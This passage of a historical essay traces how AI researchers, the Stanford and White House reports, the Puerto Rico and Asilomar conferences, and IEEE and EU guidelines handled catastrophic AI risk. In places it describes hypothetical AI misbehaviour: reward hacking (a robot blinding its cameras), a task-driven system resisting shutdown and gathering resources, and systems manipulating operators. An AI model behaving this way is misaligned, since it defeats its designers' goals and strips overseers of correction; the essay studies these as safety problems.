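Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, criticized this sentence in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He took it to mean that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, and said he had never known serious AI researchers to take that view publicly. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He objected that the panel had given no argument or evidence,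 and he suspected that its members were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as attacks.

Russell's complaint about the missing argument is justified. His reading of the sentence is less certain, because "a race of superhuman robots" may only have meant the walking, scheming robots seen in films. The panel's history favours this narrower reading. According to New Scientist, the 2009 panel agreed unanimously that human-level AI is possible in principle, and several of its members were now writing for the Stanford study. If they still believed that, they worded the sentence carelessly. The warnings about scare-mongering are consistent with Russell's suspicion about the panel's motive, but the panel may simply have been tired of questions about killer robots.

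### A poll about timing

Etzioni had been making a similar case in public for some time. After Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced fears about AI, the writer Ramez Naam objected that none of them was an AI researcher and collected the views of people who were. His 2015 Marginal Revolution post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, begins with Etzioni, who argued that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a reply on Slate Star Codex, listed prominent researchers who had taken the risk seriously.

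Etzioni also had technical reasons for doubting that general intelligence was near. In the Scientific American interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go, had learned from 30 million board positions. He argued that few real problems come with that much labelled data, and that a student preparing for an exam has much less.

In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the question of expert opinion with a poll. He was challenging the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worrying about AI to a wide audience and cited surveys of researchers on when human-level AI might arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for their long records of contribution to the field.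 Its only question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September. The headline was that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

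The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, replied with Russell in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had not asked anyone about a threat. Etzioni had inferred that there was no cause for worry by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom, too, thought that the typical expert gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

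Concern about AI had never depended on expecting human-level AI soon. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on AI risk wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to begin anyway, because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

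Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey that did ask about harm. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence of concern than Etzioni's dates, but it is weak, because only 29 of the 100 answered and the 15 percent covers outcomes that are merely bad as well as existential catastrophe. Etzioni also had some reason to distrust the wider survey. Only those 29 of its 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants might be expected to predict that it will arrive early.

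Dafoe and Russell argued from history against confident dismissal. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens, since people rarely retell the cases in which the sceptics were right.

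Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not address the objection that a question about dates cannot measure concern. He concluded that "time will tell" on their remaining differences. Experts still disagreed in 2025, when *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasted Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent chance of catastrophe with AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

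The poll supports the Stanford panel's claim that no threat was imminent, because only six of the eighty fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years. But it counts against the panel's claim that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, since sixty expected superintelligence eventually.

### The White House report

In October 2016 the US government published its own assessment, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. An interagency subcommittee prepared it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses.

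The council bluntly described a worst case in which people would lose control of their future "at best" and be "extinct at worst". It associated this scenario with science fiction and "influential industry leaders", and said "many researchers" held the more positive view that intelligent systems will work as helpers and teammates. This contrast left out that some researchers, including Russell, shared the fear.

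The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified. The council said these policies should tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Neither the 2009 panel nor the Stanford panel had offered this reason.

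A government does not have to decide who is right if the same actions are best in both cases. In 2016 the two lists of policies overlapped a good deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was one of the groups most worried about extinction. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collected some of the public comments. In MIRI's own comment, its director, Nate Soares, recommended against broad regulation and asked for technical research. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also asked for research, for instance on how to stop an algorithm from resisting human attempts to interrupt it.

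The two lists did not fully overlap, though. Soares also wanted governments, in the long term, to give developers incentives to cooperate instead of racing one another. A government that did not believe in the danger would have much less reason to do that. Even where both lists include the same research, the council's argument does not establish how much to spend on it, and a government that takes extinction seriously should probably spend far more than one that does not.

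The council claimed more agreement on timing than its own evidence supports. It reported, and shared, a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and in its covering letter it called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. Yet a footnote gives a range of expert opinion that starts at 2030, only 14 years ahead. The council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Those respondents could hardly have considered it very unlikely by 2036.

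The council cited AI100 for the history of the field and as an example of forecasting, along with the 2009 AAAI panel and a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, but it cited none of them for its conclusion about superintelligence. The Stanford report is unlikely to have strongly influenced that conclusion, because it came out only a month before the council's own report, after the workshops had ended and the call for comments had closed.

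AAAI co-hosted one of the five workshops, and Stephen Smith submitted a comment on its behalf. Smith wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not lead anyone to curtail AI research. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He thought exaggerated optimism and pessimism were both harmful, partly because disappointment could produce a backlash against AI research. Both comments combine a judgment about the evidence with an interest in protecting the field, but nothing in them suggests the judgment was insincere.

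Smith's comment also asked for safety work more strongly than the Stanford report did. He called research on safer and more robust AI urgent and wanted funding for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". He argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. The council later recommended that AI professionals and their societies work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The shared phrase suggests that AAAI's comment had some effect, although the council could also have picked up the phrase at its workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh.

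MIRI called the council's report "very promising" and thought its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Bill Hibbard had criticised the 2009 panel for calming the public too soon. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he mocked the council for repeating a comparison between the promise of AI and that of mobile computing. He speculated that its staff knew better and wanted to avoid alarming people.

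The council asked its subcommittee to keep watching for milestones on the way to general AI and to report on them to senior officials. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several, such as a robot that could do all kinds of household cleaning as well as a person, or a system that learned to translate English to Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese to French. The government's next major publication on AI, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, appeared in December 2016 and dealt with jobs.

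President Obama explained the thinking behind the milestones in an interview with Wired that autumn. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw some prudence in looking for signs of general intelligence. If it was three or five decades off, he said, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Watching for signs would be enough if the problem could be solved between the first clear signs and the arrival of the machines. The two advocates who wrote for the World Economic Forum expected the safety work to take several decades, so by their estimate a government that waited for the signs would start too late.

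## 2015 to 2017: loss of control as a technical research problem

While the Stanford panel and the White House were setting catastrophic scenarios aside, other researchers used an equally moderate tone to get people to work on them. Much of this effort ran through the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks. The institute asked AI researchers to agree that AI systems should do what people want and that ensuring this would take research, without asking them to declare that AI might destroy humanity.

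### The Puerto Rico conference

In early January 2015 about 80 people met in San Juan for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, including Horvitz, Selman, Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind. Attendees included Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden and Tom Dietterich, who had served on the 2009 panel, and Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson, who had not. The institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), which gives participants' biographies, also lists economists, lawyers, a hedge-fund partner and a manager from Google's public policy team.

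After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four sessions of about three hours each. Three covered jobs and the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. The fourth, late on the Sunday afternoon, was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge joined the discussion. Researchers who thought this subject silly could still come for the other three sessions.

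The organisers barred journalists and forbade anyone to share a participant's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. They did not announce the conference until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a forum post from that month. Unlike the AAAI panel in 2009, they had a finished statement ready when the news came out, an open letter released on 11 January.

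Some press coverage still made the letter sound alarming. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported that the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase the letter does not contain. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic". He wanted a "sober research agenda", and he listed scaremongering first among the views that were drowning it out. But Tegmark was worried too. In the same essay he wrote that the arrival of thinking machines would be the most important event in human history, and that it could turn out to be the best or the worst.

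Tegmark's essay and the letter therefore show a choice about presentation much more clearly than anything that survives from 2009. Tegmark believed the stakes were enormous and said so under his own name, yet he helped circulate a letter that did not mention this. Anyone could read both, so this was not deception, but the letter's mildness is poor evidence of how worried its organisers were.

### Selman's explanation of the change

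Selman explained in his talk why opinion in the field had changed since he and Horvitz chaired the AAAI panel. He recalled that the mood in 2009 had favoured careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action", and that warnings about risk "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he said, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

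Selman's main reason was that, after more than fifty years of trying, researchers were getting machine perception to work. They had developed much of AI, including planning, search and reasoning, on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing did. Selman said that Stanley, the robot car Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once systems could start to see and hear, engineers could combine perception with decades of existing techniques, which Selman thought would be a "game changer".

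Growth in computing power and data had also helped, because neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, had needed several orders of magnitude more of both. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on a scale the field had never seen. Selman also noted, as an aside, that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had abandoned neural networks. If experts failed to foresee the most important development of the next five years, their impression in 2009 that nothing dramatic was coming deserved less weight than the panel gave it.

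Selman still saw large gaps. He borrowed an example from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but nobody knew how to give a machine the common sense to work that out.

Researchers changed their minds because the machines got better, and none of the reasons on the slides is a new argument about control. This suggests that the earlier scepticism was mostly about timing. Selman co-chaired the panel, so he is a good witness to the mood of 2009, but "a good fraction" is his impression, not a count.

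Selman also wrote that researchers had no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain dangerous experiments or ban them. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, which already existed. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems. These could include proven limits on a system's behaviour, or a separate AI module that monitored the system while it ran. He presented this work to his colleagues as a source of "many interesting research opportunities".

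### The letter and the research agenda

The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. It begins with the field's successes and mentions the possible end of disease and poverty. The signatories then recommend more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and its only reference to danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

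The letter cites the 2009 AAAI panel as a precedent, though the panel's members had doubted that there was much to fear. The citation was partly justified, because the panel had also asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave. It was also useful because it let researchers treat the subject as an existing interest of their professional society.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out in detail the agenda attached to the letter, divided into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities cover the economy, law and ethics, and four topics in computer science: verification, validity, security and control. The long-term priorities are the same four topics applied to much more capable systems.

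Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. The system is also valid if meeting those requirements produces the behaviour people want. A proof about an AI system shows that its behaviour will meet the requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions, but the requirements may be wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again, so proving that it meets its specification would not help the owner.

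Control is the topic that changes most between the two parts. In the short term it means keeping people meaningfully in charge of vehicles and weapons, for instance when a self-driving car hands the wheel back to its driver. In the long term the concern is close to the catastrophic scenario. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing. A machine told to keep a warehouse stocked would have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. It would also have a reason to acquire more resources and freedom of action, since these help with almost any task. Russell and colleagues asked for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people correct them or turn them off.

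Russell and colleagues discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion mainly at the very end of their last long-term topic, and mostly by quoting others. They quote Horvitz's list of questions for the Stanford study and the 2009 panel's request for more research. They also quote the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the rest of that sentence, in which the panel was also sceptical about large-scale loss of control. They may have cut it only for length, but the cut removed the part of the panel's view that fitted the topic of control least well.

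Russell and colleagues justified spending money on the long-term topics by comparing the research to home insurance. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300, but the owner can still sensibly pay $400 for a policy. They argued that the chance of very capable AI likewise needs only to be "non-negligible" to justify a "modest investment". Sceptics could accept this argument and remain sceptical. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer pays out after a fire, whereas safety research may fail, and a modest investment is the right answer only if the risk is small.

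Even this agenda met resistance. In their conclusion, Russell and colleagues wrote that people had called it "anti-AI", which they vigorously contested.

### Signatures and grants

More than 70 people had signed the open letter by the day of its release, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). AAAI reprinted the letter that winter in its AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to the editor's note, nearly 7,000 people had signed by then, many of them AAAI Fellows. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Etzioni and Bostrom both signed too, a year before they argued about the AAAI poll.

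The signatories agreed that AI systems should do what their users want, but they may have agreed about nothing else. The signatures don't show whether they were thinking of self-driving cars or of extinction. Musk read the list in the stronger sense and pledged $10 million. He said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," although the word "safety" is not in the letter.

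*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the first awards that July. The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each, with most of the money coming from Musk. Open Philanthropy added a further $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

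The projects were as mixed as the agenda. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and three teams worked on systems that learn people's preferences by observing them. Dietterich worked on learning systems that detect situations they cannot handle. Manuela Veloso, another member of the 2009 panel, worked on systems that explain their decisions. Other grants went to research on employment and on human control of weapons. Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million for a centre on AI policy and related technical work.

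Open Philanthropy described these as the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. It acknowledged that the research might turn out to be useless and that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, was somewhat under-represented. It also acknowledged that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to be worth the paperwork.

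### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) filled much of the gap on deep learning. The paper, by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five problems in machine learning terms. One of the researchers, Paul Christiano, had been in Puerto Rico and had support from the institute's grants.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Most public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They illustrated every problem with an office cleaning robot.

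Two of the problems arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. *Negative side effects* occur when the objective leaves out things people care about. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box might knock over a vase in its path. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system satisfies the objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its cameras.

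*Scalable oversight* concerns objectives that are right but impractical to check often. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but users would not want it to ask about every object. The other two problems come from learning. *Safe exploration* means trying new things without doing something disastrous, such as pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means behaving sensibly in a setting unlike the training environment. For example, a robot trained on a factory floor should not use harsh factory chemicals in an office.

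The treatment of side effects shows what this style of work made possible. An obvious remedy is to give the robot a penalty that grows with the distance *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀) between the room's current state *s*ₜ and its starting state *s*₀. But the robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That works better, but if the robot is carrying something heavy, suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. Any such measure also depends on how the designer represents the room, because a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

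Each of these proposals is specific enough for an experiment to show that it fails, and a student can test the next one on a simulated robot. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments throughout their paper. One was to train a speech recogniser on clear recordings and test whether it could detect when it was performing badly on noisy or accented speech.

### What the restatement gained and lost

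In an interview that August for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Dario Amodei explained the thinking behind the paper. He thought people might eventually face the extreme scenarios. If a system more powerful than humans had the problems in the paper, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He called his disagreement with people who worried about the long term "more tactical". He wanted problems that researchers could test, so that each result would help them decide what to try next.

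The paper pleased people who had little patience for talk of superintelligence. Amodei quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions," and guessed that Etzioni had earlier been skeptical largely because the concerns were vague. Ariel Conn, who introduced the interview, had noticed something similar while watching that summer's White House symposia on AI, where researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues but then described their own work on control and transparency. Restating loss of control as a technical problem gave these researchers a version they could study and publish on in the ordinary way. It may not have changed their opinion of the larger risk.

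This framing could also leave out the reason for urgency. A company whose robots break vases will lose customers and fix the robots, so it has little need for outside researchers to start decades early. The argument for starting early was that people might not get a second chance if a sufficiently capable system failed. Amodei's cycle of testing and improvement works only while failures are survivable, and in the catastrophic scenario they might not be.

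Some of the problems may change in kind as systems improve. In the paper, oversight is hard because people have limited time to check a system's work. If a system were far more capable than its supervisor, the supervisor might be unable to judge its work even with unlimited time. A method that reduces the time needed for oversight might not solve this second problem, and success on cleaning robots could make people more confident than they should be.

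Amodei and colleagues openly acknowledged the risk of larger accidents, which they called "more difficult to gauge" but worth preparing for. They cited Bostrom and pointed out that greater autonomy would make all five problems more serious. They also listed the organisations that had raised the alarm, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford, under the heading "Futurist Community". The heading politely separated those organisations from the paper's own project, which it placed firmly within empirical science.

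### The Asilomar principles of 2017

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the biologists and the AAAI panel had each met. This time the organisers wanted an agreed text, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they produced it. They collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and revised the list after surveying the invitees. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported.

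The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 principles that survived and groups the last five as "longer-term issues". These five are much more direct than the 2015 letter. One requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems that recursively improve or copy themselves. Another allows superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A third, called Capability Caution, advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts have no consensus. Four months earlier, the Stanford panel had written that superhuman robots were probably not possible.

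A high threshold favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Capability Caution because he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy supported the same principle because he thought safety researchers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do.

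The 90 percent figure also covers only the people who took part. Blue and Hogan (2024) object in *Getting democracy wrong* that the institute chose the participants and left out leading critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. They see the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a moral priority, at the expense of addressing harms that AI already causes. The text of the principles only partly supports this view. Thirteen of them, listed under "ethics and values", cover matters such as privacy, responsibility and transparency in the courts. But none mentions bias or discrimination, which researchers such as Buolamwini would probably have raised.

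The participants agreed that AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The first phrase explicitly includes human extinction among the risks to be addressed. The second leaves the size of the effort open, because expected impact depends on a probability that the principles do not give. People who put the chance of extinction at one in ten or at one in a billion could therefore sign the same text.

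## 2017 to 2021: long-term risk in ethics guidelines

After the second Asilomar conference, more and more professional societies and governments wrote ethics guidelines for AI. Two of the largest groups published drafts and asked for comments, so anyone can compare the drafts with the final texts. Both groups cut most of what they had drafted about catastrophic scenarios. One group explained its cut in a sentence, and the main explanation for the other group's cut comes from a member who opposed it.

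### The IEEE's missing chapter

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society that writes technical standards and has more than 400,000 members. More than a hundred specialists contributed to the first draft of its guidance on AI, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). One of the draft's eight committees, led by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, wrote a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

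The committee expected that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It thought unprecedented prosperity was possible but "by no means guaranteed". It gave no dates or probabilities and did not mention extinction. Most of the chapter is practical advice, drawn from Bostrom and Yudkowsky as well as from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The committee argued for starting early on safety because it may be hard to add later, and gave the programming language C as an example. The designers of C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. This saved memory but made it easy for a program to copy text into a space too small to hold it, an error attackers still exploit. The designers might have avoided the problem if they had been thinking about security. The committee feared that AI developers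 could similarly commit to a method that produces capable systems nobody can make safe.

The committee therefore wanted systems to be "safe by design", meaning that they should behave well even without external restraints. A system that has strong reasons to manipulate its operators, and fails only because its options are restricted, does not qualify. The committee also asked organisations to set up review boards for projects aimed at very capable AI, and to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system doing far better than expected, rapidly improving itself or resisting correction. It wanted researchers who thought their laboratory was neglecting safety to be able to tell the wider field without fear of retribution.

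The IEEE kept the chapter on AGI and superintelligence in the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2017. The first edition, from 2019, has eleven chapters, and none of them is about either subject. According to the acknowledgments, three committees' chapters are missing "for timing reasons", and the IEEE could publish them once they had passed review. These were the chapter on AGI and superintelligence, one on autonomous weapons, and one on extended reality, which includes virtual reality.

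The stated reason is plausible, since the IEEE also left out the chapter on extended reality, which is not an alarming subject. Mallah himself sat on the initiative's executive committee, as did Sven Koenig, one of the sceptics who had commented to the White House in 2016. However, chapters on well-being, classical ethics, policy and machines that respond to emotion were ready in time, although none of them had been in the 2016 draft. The IEEE did not explain what had delayed the AGI chapter, and there is no documented evidence that anyone objected to its content.

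The finished edition recommends that governments and companies identify decisions they should never delegate to AI, but it has no chapter on keeping control of highly capable systems.

### The European draft of December 2018

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, and their first task was to write ethics guidelines. In a draft published that December, they listed five "critical concerns". Four were the identification of people without their consent, AI systems that pose as human, governments' scoring of their citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was headed "Potential longer-term concerns", and the group warned readers that it had been "highly controversial" among its members.

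The group gave three examples of the fifth concern, all in what seemed "the very distant future". The first was conscious AI, which might suffer in large numbers. The second was AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgments, which could make it hard to hold people responsible for what happens. The third was AGI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group explained that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guarantees that its goals will survive repeated redesign.

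The group thought the probability of such scenarios might be very low but the harm could be very high in some cases. It recommended keeping them under consideration and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. Russell and colleagues had reasoned the same way in their 2015 comparison with home insurance, but the draft is less careful about the probability. Another footnote defines a "black swan" as an event so rare that scientific methods cannot compute its probability. If these scenarios are black swans, "very low" was the members' impression rather than an estimate.

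Grouping the three examples also made the passage easier to attack. A reader who found the idea of conscious machines absurd could dismiss self-improving AGI too, although the worry about whether its values would survive redesign does not depend on consciousness.

The consultation had received more than 500 comments when it closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, described the response in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which she wrote in her own name. She called AGI and artificial moral agents "the most blatant example" of a subject on which the comments conflicted, and wrote that the group's members were divided in the same way. People also disagreed about the draft's tone, which some thought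 too negative and others too optimistic. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, thought it too negative. It warned that a negative tone might put students off careers in AI, and said the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress".

### What remained in April 2019

The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. They still contain a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which recommends regular assessments because the impact could be high and the future is uncertain, but does not name anyone to carry them out. The group moved the three examples to a footnote, where it noted that many people consider such things unrealistic. It removed the explanations of how each might cause harm and the recommendation to invest in research.

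The footnote states the disagreement openly but very briefly. It contrasts "some" with "many others" without giving numbers or reasons, so a policymaker could not tell from it why anyone was worried.

The German journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed members about the changes. They wrote in *No red lines* that the long-term section had disappeared completely, which is a slight exaggeration. They also reported that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. The article gives no reason beyond a feeling that the section went too far. Floridi had written in the magazine Aeon in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, so he, at least, probably objected out of conviction.

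Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the section's leading defender. He told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but the group should not ignore them. The members may therefore have disagreed less about how likely the scenarios were than about whether a very unlikely danger belonged in the guidelines. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, helped Metzinger draft some text late in the process, but none of it reached the final version. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

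### Metzinger and the red lines

Metzinger's second complaint was about present-day uses of AI. He said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated face recognition and AI that does not disclose that it is AI. According to Metzinger, the industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document.

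The public draft is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. It lists all four subjects under the heading "critical concerns" and notes that the group might still shorten the list. If the group softened the red lines, it began doing so before the draft was published in December 2018, so comparing the draft with the final text would not reveal that step. Metzinger (2019) told the European Parliament on 19 March, before the final text came out, that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines and that industry dominated the guidelines.

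Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies and three from lobbying associations, who together made up half of the group, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported much of Metzinger's account. She said that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had tried to play down the risks of AI. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

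The Commission does not seem to have answered Metzinger's charge directly, and the closest thing to a reply is Smuha's article. She wrote that the Commission had deliberately chosen a diverse group from 28 countries, and that turning principles into practical steps required people who build and use AI as well as philosophers. That is a fair reason to include companies, but it does not explain why they needed half the seats. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission later refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

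In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed published the day after the guidelines, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject. He praised their basis in European fundamental rights. But he wrote that the real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". He accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and delay regulation.

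That accusation fits the red lines better than the long-term section. Companies have an interest in avoiding bans on products they could sell now. The only members Klöver and Fanta name as opposing the long-term section were academics. Industry may have opposed it too, but nobody has documented that.

The red lines returned in April 2021, when the Commission proposed an AI law that would ban some uses, including social scoring by public authorities. The proposal contained no rules for artificial general intelligence.

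### Near-term and long-term concerns

Both the IEEE and the European group had put long-term risk in a separate part, which they could cut without rewriting anything else. In its final text, the European group kept its general requirements for human oversight and technical robustness, both of which bear on loss of control. By this time several researchers had begun to question whether long-term risk should be treated as a separate subject.

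In their 2019 article *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that researchers had divided into near-term and long-term camps, and that this was a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. Work on making today's systems reliable and understandable may help with more capable ones. The rules and institutions governments create now will also shape how later systems develop.

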